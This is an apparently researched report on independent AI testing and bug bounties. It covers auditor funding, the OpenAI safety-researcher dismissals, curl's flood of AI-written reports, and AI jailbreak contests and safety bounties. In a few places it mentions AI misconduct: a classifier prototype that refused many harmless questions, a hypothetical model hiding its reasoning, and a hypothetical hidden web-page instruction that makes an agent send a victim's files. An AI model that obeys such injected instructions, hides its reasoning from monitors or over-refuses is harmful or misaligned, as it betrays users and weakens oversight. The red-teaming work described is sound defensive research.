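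Donations don't make a tester fully independent. METR is funded by donations, but it also uses free model access and computing credit from the companies it assesses. It took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, and it says it discloses any conflict of interest it can't remove. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluators from Faculty. CNBC reports that Anthropic defended this arrangement as urgent but said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

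### A federal clearinghouse

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and oversee them. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the auditors, but the clearinghouse would choose the firm for each audit, so a developer could not simply switch firms after a report it disliked. The proposal leaves the testing to private firms, partly because the Federation believes recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

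In their earlier plan, Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate that this would come to $10 million to $50 million per company. At the rough prices Brundage and colleagues give for AI audits, $10 million would buy at most ten audits at the second of their four assurance levels. Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, an independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference.

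An opt-in fee is easier to introduce than a tax, but if developers can leave after a harsh audit, the clearinghouse may start to worry about keeping them happy, as Ines did. Congress could prevent this by making the fee compulsory, or by requiring developers that leave to keep paying for several years.

Central assignment also has drawbacks. A developer has a reason to choose a tester who already knows its systems, since an outsider may spend weeks learning them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in such cases. The clearinghouse would also have to match testers to subjects, and for a biology test it might have only two testers to draw from. If one public body controls accreditation, assignments and much of the money, a political appointee who wanted favourable reports could pressure every tester in the country.

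### What testers may see and publish

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 about how developers should work with evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that they want developers to rely on evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff.

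The clearinghouse would mainly change who chooses and supports the testers, while the letter is mainly about what testers can see and say. A randomly assigned tester could still be misled if the developer selects what they see, and even a tester with full access and editorial control could soften a report to get invited back. Inviting several groups reduces that second risk, because a lenient report would stand out beside two critical ones, as long as all three are published.

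Developers had already accepted part of this in principle. Anthropic's chief executive said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations as saying that, as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

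Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports. Its standard practice is to remove confidential information, and evaluators can say whether it made major cuts.

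Companies have good reason to worry that an evaluator could take a training method to a competitor. One proposal under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it would also make each evaluator more dependent on a single developer and prevent the clearinghouse from moving evaluators freely between companies.

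Trade secrets and safety findings can also overlap. Suppose a tester discovers that a new training method makes a model hide its reasoning. The method may be the developer's most valuable secret, but the public can't judge the risk without knowing something about it. A neutral reviewer with access to the full report, rather than the developer or the tester, could decide how much to disclose.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

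Outside testers also depend on a company's employees to speak frankly. In October 2026 three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said that OpenAI had fired them the previous week on pretexts. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to the Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the company actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual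 property. Wang said the stated reason for her firing was that she had accessed an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI said all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator. The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a company statement that describes "a significant breach of trust". OpenAI denied that it fires people for raising concerns and said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

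Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers say they received nothing in writing. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but ITPro lists METR among the four assessors that OpenAI chose in November. He also said that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outsiders. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, this could harm an evaluation, because employees who aren't sure what they may tell a tester will probably say less. Before a test begins, the developer and the tester could agree in writing what staff may discuss, and a certification scheme could refuse to recognise tests without such an agreement.

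### Compulsory tests and tests for show

Governments could impose many of these safeguards by law, but Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement. Assessors then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about voluntary testing, which a company may do to reassure the public without really wanting to find problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

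The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Center's guidelines also call for assessors to examine incentives inside the company. For instance, if managers earn a bonus for releasing a model on time, a tester should know that before relying on the managers' account of a delayed safety check.

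Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of the work. This would make it riskier for an evaluator to do only the minimum, whether or not the law requires the test.

The evidence from Gujarat partly supports both O'Shaughnessy and Bauer-Kahan. Audits there had been compulsory for more than a decade, and many had become a formality that factories bought as cheaply as they could. But the reform also relied on compulsion, because factories might well have refused their randomly assigned auditors if given the choice.

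## How a cybersecurity bug bounty works

The factories in Gujarat could hire auditors who wrote what the owners wanted to read. A company with a public bug bounty can't choose who reports flaws to it, and it doesn't have to trust those people, because its staff can check each reported flaw. But the company writes the rules, judges the reports and decides the rewards, so the hunters (people who look for flaws in the hope of a bounty) have to trust the company.

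### One report from start to finish

Suppose an online shop runs a bounty through HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes, and a hunter called Tomas opens a customer account at the shop. He first reads the published scope, which covers the shop's website and app but not the separate firm that delivers its parcels. The shop forbids attacks that could take the site offline and tells hunters to stop once they have seen enough personal data to prove a flaw. These limits keep hunters away from systems the shop doesn't own and reduce the risk that a test will hurt customers. In return, the shop offers a safe harbour, a promise not to sue Tomas if he follows the rules.

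Tomas notices that the web address of his latest invoice ends in 5012. He changes it to 5013 and sees a stranger's name, address and order. He stops there and submits a report with the exact steps, a screenshot with the stranger's details blacked out, and a sentence on what a criminal could do with the flaw. The shop asks for exact steps so that its staff can repeat them and confirm the flaw themselves.

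A triager first rejects any report that is out of scope or plainly doesn't describe a flaw, so that the shop's engineers don't have to read it. Many reports fail at this point. curl, a free program that transfers data on billions of devices, had a bounty from April 2019 to January 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. In the first five and a half years, his team received 477 reports. Of these, 73 described real vulnerabilities, 92 ordinary bugs that didn't affect security, and 311 neither. The team could usually dismiss the worst reports within minutes, but long, plausible ones took much more work.

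Tomas's report looks plausible, so the triager creates two accounts of her own and repeats his steps. If one account can open the other's invoice, the flaw is real. Reproducing the flaw protects the shop from paying for mistaken or made-up reports.

Next she checks whether anyone has already reported it. Only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, so if another hunter described the invoice problem yesterday, Tomas gets nothing. Without this rule, the shop might pay for the same flaw dozens of times, and Tomas could tip off his friends so they could each claim a reward. The rule also gives hunters a reason to report quickly. But it's hard on someone who spends a week on a flaw and comes second, and he may have to take the company's word that someone else reported it first.

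*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes Ozment's earlier proposal for a variation in which the reward would start low and rise steadily until someone reported a flaw. A hunter who waited would earn more, but a rival might report the flaw first and collect the reward. The owner would find it hard to set the starting reward and the rate of increase without knowing how many people were looking or how hard the flaw was to find.

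### Scoring the severity

The reward depends on a flaw's severity, and hunters usually think the flaws they find are more serious than the owner does, so the two sides need a common scale. Many programmes use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public formula that turns a set of judgements about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10.

In version 3.1, the triager records whether an attacker can work over the internet, whether the attack needs special conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, whether a victim must do something such as click a link, and whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component. She then rates three kinds of harm as none, low or high: loss of confidentiality, loss of integrity (an attacker can change data) and loss of availability (an attacker can stop the system working). The table shows how small changes to the invoice flaw would affect its score.

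| What an attacker could do | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Log in and see a few harmless details of other customers' orders | 4.3 | Medium |
| Log in and read everyone's invoices | 6.5 | Medium |
| Read everyone's invoices without logging in | 7.5 | High |
| Log in and both read and change everyone's invoices | 8.1 | High |

The formula for the score is fixed, but people can disagree about the ratings that go into it. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne* (2026) compares how NIST and HackerOne scored the same flaws. For one flaw, they agreed about how an attacker would get in, but HackerOne rated the harm to confidentiality and integrity as low, while NIST rated it as high because it saw no stated limit on the harm. The basic score also ignores what the data is about, so the same flaw would score no higher at an abortion clinic than at the shop. curl's team doesn't use the numbers,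 and instead sorts flaws into low, medium, high and critical, often by comparing them with recent cases.

### Payment, repair and disclosure

The shop now pays Tomas. Hunters who found flaws in curl earned roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. Paying more for serious flaws encourages hunters to look for them, and quick, reliable payment makes selling a flaw to criminals less tempting.

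After the payment, the shop's engineers still have to protect customers by making the site check who owns an invoice before displaying it. The triager then repeats Tomas's steps to confirm that the repair works. Tomas keeps the flaw secret in the meantime and may publish it after an agreed period, which security specialists call coordinated disclosure. The delay gives the shop time to act before criminals learn of the flaw. His right to publish eventually puts pressure on the shop to fix it, and publication lets other shops look for the same mistake. Stenberg explained that at curl, hunters could claim their reward only after the project had closed and published the report.

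### Invitations and rankings

Anyone can report bugs to a public programme, while in an invitation-only programme the company or the platform picks the hunters. A company that has never run a bounty might start with twenty invited hunters because it couldn't cope with hundreds of reports, or because it doesn't want strangers testing a new payment system. Maillart and colleagues point out that choosing people costs money and reduces the number of hunters.

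Platforms help with the choice by scoring hunters on their past reports. On HackerOne, hunters lose reputation when a company closes their reports as "not applicable". Companies can also use these scores to decide who may report. Node.js, a widely used free software project, now requires a score of at least 1.0 on Signal, HackerOne's measure of the quality of a hunter's past reports. Since February 2026, people without a Signal score have had to contact its security team outside HackerOne, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026).

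These rankings work a little like certification, except that hunters qualify by finding real flaws instead of passing an exam. They're less useful against people who don't care about their record. Stenberg complained that someone with a ruined reputation could open a new account the following week. In the third quarter of 2026, HackerOne began requiring hunters to verify their identities (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). This makes it harder to start again under another name. A minimum score would also make this harder, but it would block a newcomer whose first find is good.

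### From Netscape to the Pentagon

Netscape offered rewards for flaws in a test version of its web browser in 1995, and Google began paying for flaws in its Chrome browser in 2010. In 2016 the US Department of Defense ran the federal government's first bounty, Hack the Pentagon, on five of its public websites. It lasted just over three weeks and was open only to hackers the department had vetted, who could earn from $100 to $15,000 for a valid report, according to Dark Reading's *'Hack The Pentagon' Paid 117 Hackers Who Found Bugs In DoD Websites*. The department counted 1,410 participants and 1,189 reports, of which 138 described valid and unique flaws. The programme cost $150,000, about half of which went to the hackers.

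That comes to about $1,090 per valid flaw. Just over 250 people submitted reports, so more than four in five participants submitted none, and Federal News Network notes that many of the reports were duplicates. The department didn't pay for this wasted effort, which is one reason bounties look cheap.

Ash Carter, the defence secretary, said that the usual outside audit would have cost more than $1 million, according to *'Hack the Pentagon' program reveals 138 security flaws* (2016). But nobody carried out that audit on the same websites, so nobody knows what it would have found. The $150,000 was the cost of the contract, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, so it presumably excludes the time that the department's own staff spent on repairs. An audit would also have told the department which parts of the sites the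 auditors had checked, whereas a list of 138 flaws doesn't show which parts nobody examined.

### Who finds flaws, and for how long

Maillart and colleagues studied the rewards that 35 public programmes on HackerOne had paid by February 2016. Most programmes had a surge of discoveries within weeks of their launch and then a long decline. On average, the rate of discovery fell in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that pace, a programme would find flaws at about 40% of its first-week rate in week 10, and at about 16% in week 100. Twitter's programme, however, kept finding flaws at a nearly constant rate, and the busiest period for VKontakte, a Russian social network, came months after its launch.

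Programmes with twice as many hunters found about 2.1 times as many flaws. But each hunter seemed to reach a limit in a single programme, which the article puts at about 40 flaws in one place and 400 in another. Maillart and colleagues suggest that each person has particular skills and ways of thinking, and that once they have found the flaws these help them find, the next one is much harder to find.

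They also estimated what this does to a hunter's incentives. They multiplied the probability of finding a kth flaw by the total reward a hunter would have earned by then. Within one programme, the probability fell in proportion to k^−1.85 while the total reward grew as k^1.40, so the expected payoff changed as

k^−1.85 × k^1.40 = k^−0.45

Within one programme, the expected payoff from the tenth flaw was only about 35% of that from the first. For hunters who moved between programmes, the probability of finding another flaw fell much more slowly, and the expected payoff from the k-th flaw grew as k^0.19. Hunters therefore have reason to look for easy flaws in one programme and then move to the next. In months when new programmes opened, existing ones received fewer reports. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new programme was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at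 every existing programme.

Maillart and colleagues recommend that companies focus on recruiting new hunters rather than keeping those who have already done well. They also suggest publicizing major software updates, which contain code nobody has searched yet, and temporarily raising rewards when an update comes out.

The study lacks important data on how many hours people spent searching. A fall in reports could mean that few flaws are left or that the best hunters have gone elsewhere, and the company can't tell which from the number of reports. Higher rewards may bring some hunters back. Maillart and colleagues cite earlier research in which programmes that paid more received more reports, although better-paying companies may differ in other ways.

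curl's records suggest that a few people can still matter a great deal. By late 2024 the project had rewarded 69 reports from 27 people, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, had written 25. He had earned about 35% of all the money. A company that took the advice about recruiting newcomers too literally might neglect someone like him.

### The flood of machine-written reports

Bounties depend on reports not being much easier to write than to check, but language models have made them much easier to write. Turso, a database company, closed its bounty in May 2026 because a worthless report took perhaps a minute to produce and hours for its staff to deal with, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?*

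At curl, the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% in earlier years to under 5% in 2025. Some reporters sent records of crashes in functions that didn't exist. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for half an hour or more. Stenberg tried making reporters declare whether they had used AI, but LWN reports that people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also tried bans and public ridicule. At the end of January 2026 he closed the bounty to remove the incentive to send invented reports. This didn't save curl any reward money, because an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, had been paying the hunters and giving the project a further 20%.

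In the same period, skilled people got good results from AI. By October 2025 the curl team had worked through 809 possible problems that two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, had found in its code, and about 15% led to fixes, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. Not all of the problems were security flaws, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 5% for bounty reports. Still, it suggests that much of the trouble came from people who submitted chatbot output without checking it.

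Then the reports improved. By April 2026 they were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, even though curl no longer paid for them, and 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Nearly all the reporters had used AI. In June the project fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities in one release, most of them found with AI tools and one over 25 years old, according to Security.NL's *Curl patcht recordaantal kwetsbaarheden, waaronder 25 jaar oud lek*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also found more than 100 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in DCOD's *Bug bounty* (2026).

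Stenberg mainly credits better tools, rather than the closing of curl's bounty, for the drop in time-wasting reports, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, and maintainers of many other projects told him they had seen the same improvement. But money may matter more than that implies. Kommersant's *Баги от ума* (2026) reports that Google, which unlike curl had still been paying, paused its bounty for open-source software in early October 2026, saying that the great majority of the automated reports it received were invalid, and that Intel had dropped its cash rewards in September.

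Good reports exhaust the team too, because it can't dismiss them in minutes. In October 2026 curl received about ten a day for a while, and Stenberg wrote in his slides for a talk that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), that each one takes hours to days to assess. From 26 October, the project asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that outsiders could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepts that this will give attackers slightly longer to exploit them. Keeping flaws secret also helps less than it used to. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the networking program HAProxy, wrote in a LinkedIn discussion quoted by Elektroniktidningen that there was no point in hiding flaws found by widely available tools, because someone else could publish them the next day.

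AI tools are still poor at judging how much a flaw matters. In November 2026, a free scanning service from Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three weren't bugs at all. The fix suggested for the last one would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Finding 41 real problems in 45 reports is impressive for a bug finder, but a bounty hunter would have earned money for only five. The team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which probably lowered the number it confirmed.

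### How the platforms have responded

HackerOne paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty in March 2026. It has since added triage staff and begun using AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates, and since October it has given customers more control over how many reports they receive. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that the third quarter was still HackerOne's busiest on record, although the proportion of useful reports was improving. HackenProof, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, told Ng that AI handled 70% of its triage without human help. Firedancer, a cryptocurrency software project, requires hunters to destroy one SOL, a unit of cryptocurrency, for each report they want considered for a reward. They lose it even if the report is a duplicate.

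Some of the extra reports are valuable. Standoff, a Russian platform, received 18,400 reports in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. It accepted 4,700, which was 48% more than in the same months of 2025, and the number of confirmed flaws of high or critical severity rose by 68%. Companies then have to fix the flaws. HackerOne (2026) says the number of valid reports awaiting a fix rose by 131% between 2024 and 2026.

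Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, expects hunters to earn less for routine medium-severity flaws because AI makes them easy to find and more people race to report each one first. She thinks people still have an advantage with flaws that depend on how a business works, such as a refund process that customers can abuse, according to Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026). Sprague has a reason to be optimistic about human hunters because HackerOne makes money from their work, but the results from curl also suggest that AI is better at finding bugs than at judging their consequences.

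### What a valid report costs

The effect of the flood on a budget is simple to calculate. If a programme receives N reports, of which V are valid, pays an average reward of r and spends t on triage for each report, then each valid report costs

r + (N × t) / V

Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports in a year, 50 of them valid, and pays an average reward of $1,000 for each valid one. Triage costs $100 per report, about the cost of three people each spending half an hour on it at $67 an hour. Each valid report then costs the company $3,000, with $1,000 going to the reward and $2,000 to triage. If the number of reports triples and the number of valid ones stays the same, triage rises to $6,000 per valid report. Each valid report then costs $7,000, and the company's total bill goes from $150,000 to $350,000.

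At that point, rewards are only a seventh of the cost. Halving them would save just $500 per valid report, unless it also discouraged people from sending bad ones. The company would save much more by making triage cheaper. If software could reject enough junk to cut the average triage cost to $33 per report, a valid report would cost about $3,000 again, although the company would need to check that the software wasn't rejecting real flaws.

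A minimum reputation score would also help. Suppose it kept out 2,000 of the 3,000 reports, including five valid ones. Each of the remaining 45 valid reports would cost about $3,200, less than half as much as before. But the other five flaws would still be in the company's software, and one might be the most serious of the year.

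## Bug bounties run on AI models and what they found

A company that pays people to make an AI model misbehave first has to decide what counts as misbehaviour, and AI companies disagree. Ordinary software flaws are easier to identify, such as one that lets a customer of an online shop read another customer's invoice. A few AI companies have paid for evidence of bias and a few for jailbreaks, but most pay only for flaws that would earn a reward in any other software.

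### Twitter and DEF CON

In July 2021 Twitter offered prizes for evidence that one of its programs was biased. The program selected which part of a large photo to show in people's feeds, and users had complained that it favored white faces. Twitter published the code and gave anyone a week to show how it could cause harm. Judges scored each entry on the type of harm, the number of people affected and the quality of the evidence. First prize was $3,500, and the prizes totaled $7,000.

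Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won Twitter's bounty contest by altering pictures of faces and showing that its image-cropping program tended to prefer the younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned versions. Other winners found that the program could crop out elderly and disabled people and that it favoured Latin script over Arabic. Twitter announced the findings, and Kulynych published his code so that others could check his result. The prizes totalled $7,000, and Twitter had already begun to phase out the program.

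Two years later, 2,244 visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, attacked eight language models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Each visitor got 50 minutes at a laptop and a list of 21 challenges, such as making a model reveal a hidden credit card number. They competed for points and a few graphics cards, so this was more a contest than a bounty. Visitors succeeded in about 15% of roughly 17,000 conversations, and the organisers published a report and the data in 2024.

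The event showed that people with no special training could make every kind of model on offer break its rules. But 50 minutes is too short for the slow approach many jailbreaks need, and visitors didn't know whose model they were attacking. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well any one company's model would resist an expert with a month to attack it.

### Anthropic's challenges

Anthropic gave experts more time and a much narrower target. In August 2024 it invited selected researchers, through HackerOne, to look for universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works across a whole set of forbidden requests, so anyone who copied one could use it to get a model's help with each step of making a weapon. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one.

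The researchers were attacking a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that check users' questions and the main model's answers and block exchanges about subjects such as chemical weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. To win, a participant had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

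However, the prototype refused so many harmless questions that Anthropic couldn't have used it in a product. The company built a version that refused far fewer and opened it to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anyone could try to pass eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

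This time, four participants passed every level. Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 conversations and an estimated 3,700 hours of work. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another's to be borderline universal. It paid the four $55,000 in total.

That is about $15 per hour of participants' time, and 335 of the 339 participants earned nothing. Anthropic could hardly have hired that many experienced red-teamers at that rate. But the challenge lasted only a week and drew a lot of publicity, and people may not work every month for such a small chance of being paid.

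The public and the invited experts attacked different systems. The system the public attacked had fewer questions and was less quick to refuse, so the results don't show that the public is better than the experts at finding flaws.

In May 2025 Anthropic ran another invitation-only round on an updated version, with rewards of up to $25,000. In January 2026 it reported on a cheaper design, which red-teamers had tested for 1,700 hours in about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. Because the defences changed each time, the combined hours from all these rounds don't measure the strength of any system that Anthropic has used.

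### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs contests on other companies' models. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 AI agents in its arena, in 44 scenarios that resembled real jobs. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 got an agent to break its rules. Gray Swan's researchers reported that nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models weren't much more resistant.

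In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its red-teaming arena with $300,000 in prizes for people who jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Unlike a developer's own bounty, a contest like this can compare models from different developers under the same conditions.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI started much as Anthropic did, with a prize for one universal jailbreak, but it has since moved towards a permanent private programme.

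| Start | Model | Test | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | Five questions on biology | $25,000 |
| July 2026, ongoing | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | OpenAI's set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

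In the first two rounds, OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several different jailbreaks. From the GPT-5 round onwards, a winning prompt also had to avoid setting off OpenAI's moderation, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025). This makes the test more realistic, because a jailbreak is less useful to a criminal if it alerts the company.

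The April 2026 round had no fixed second prize, though OpenAI could choose to pay for partial successes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the company invited trusted biology red-teamers from a list it had already vetted and also considered new applicants. All participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering prompts, answers, findings and messages.

OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, but hasn't published the standard it uses to vet them. A gifted amateur who was turned away wouldn't know what to learn before applying again.

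In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the reward (OpenAI, 2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* links the increase to the growing importance of safety as models become more capable. OpenAI may also have raised the reward because nobody had won and it wanted to attract better people, or because somebody had won quickly and it wanted more reports of the same kind. Its announcements give no results for any of the four rounds, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is closest to the truth.

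In late October, the programme's public page still listed GPT-5.6 as the model in scope. OpenAI has promised to tell its researchers about later changes, but outsiders may not hear about them.

### Two public programmes at OpenAI

OpenAI (2023) opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, offering up to $20,000 for ordinary security flaws but did not pay people for making a model say something dangerous. The company argued that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. People could report these issues through a separate form.

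On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its original programme, which it now calls the Security Bug Bounty. Suppose Tomas, the hypothetical bounty hunter, hides an instruction in a web page that makes a victim's AI agent send him the victim's private files. This might not meet the usual definition of a security vulnerability, because the agent is using access that the victim gave it. But it harms the victim, so the new programme would pay Tomas for reporting it if the attack works at least half the time.

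| | Security Bug Bounty | Safety Bug Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | April 2023 | March 2026 |
| Pays for | Flaws that give people access to data or functions they shouldn't have | Hijacked agents, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, ways around bans and other account controls |
| Top reward in March 2026 | $100,000 | $7,500 |
| Published results | 409 flaws rewarded by March 2026 | None so far |

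The $7,500 figure comes from Quinn, and the figure of 409 flaws comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Abdullahi's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reports that OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, so it rewarded about as many in the following year as in the first two years together. OpenAI raised the maximum reward fivefold in March 2025, which may have attracted more hunters, but it also had more products for them to attack.

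The Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI's examples are getting a model to use rude language or repeat something anyone could find with a search engine. The exclusion also covers more serious jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in private campaigns like the biology bounties. Someone who discovers how to get dangerous help outside biology may have no way to be paid for reporting it, though OpenAI says it may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy.

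OpenAI largely stands by its argument from 2023. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, a report to the Safety Bug Bounty must describe a problem that a clear set of steps would fix, and the company won't reward requests for general improvements. But OpenAI now accepts that some safety problems are also bugs.

Its rewards still suggest that it takes security flaws more seriously than safety flaws. In March 2026 the most serious security flaw could earn over 13 times as much as the most serious safety flaw, even though a hijacked agent can expose the same private files as a stolen password.

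### The loyalty levels

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI raised the rewards in its Security Bug Bounty. The midpoint of the reward range for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A critical flaw in a main product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The maximum for an exceptional flaw stays at $100,000, but bonuses can raise it to about $172,000.

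Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* describes how the bonuses work. OpenAI multiplies the basic reward by 1.30 if the flaw is in a recently launched feature and by 1.15 if the report is of high quality. Hunters at the top loyalty level get a further increase. OpenAI's example of an exceptional flaw comes to $171,925, and

171,925 / (100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15) = 1.15

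so the top loyalty level must be worth 15%. The same bonuses turn a basic reward of $30,000 into about $51,577, which is OpenAI's other example, for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. Under the old rules that flaw would have earned $6,500. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that both sums are illustrations and that OpenAI hasn't paid either of them.

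The old rewards look low. Punto Informatico reports that the group Parameter Labs got $5,000 for a flaw that exposed users' private chats. OpenAI will apply the new rates to reports it hasn't yet paid for, and will pay the difference on rewards from the 30 days before the announcement. That is sensible, because otherwise anyone who reported a flaw in October would have earned more by waiting.

The loyalty scheme has five levels, the highest of which is called "31337", hacker slang for "elite". Like HackerOne's reputation scores, the levels are tiers that hunters earn by taking part. Punto Informatico says that the loyalty bonus favours people who have been in the programme longest. The level would be decent evidence of skill at finding security flaws if OpenAI counts valid reports and their severity, but if it counts only time, a hunter with three years of trivial reports could outrank a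 newcomer who found two critical flaws.

Either way, a hunter at a higher level earns more money but gets no extra access. Another developer would also learn little from the level about the hunter's skill with jailbreaks, because the programme that awards it doesn't pay for jailbreaks.

### What Google, Microsoft and Anthropic will pay for

Google and Microsoft would be far more likely to pay Tomas for finding a way to make an AI assistant forward a stranger's email than to pay Ines, the hypothetical chemist, for a jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a poison.

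Google excludes jailbreaks from its rewards. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of AI companies' policies as of August 2025, Google has argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. The first argument is a good reason not to pay someone for making a chatbot swear at them, but a poor reason to ignore Ines's jailbreak, because a poisoner wants to hurt people who aren't in the chat.

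Google already had a separate programme for abuse of its products when it launched a bounty specifically for AI in October 2025. The bounty pays up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, for flaws such as one that lets an attacker make an AI assistant act against its user's wishes. It still excludes jailbreaks, and Google asks people to report harmful answers through the product's feedback button.

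Microsoft's bounty for its Copilot assistant offered up to $30,000. It excluded answers that were merely wrong, biased or offensive, and attacks whose results only the attacker would see. Microsoft changed its AI rules more often than any other company in the study, mostly to adjust how it graded and priced flaws. It also publishes a table that defines severity ratings for AI flaws, which helps researchers decide whether a flaw is worth a week of work.

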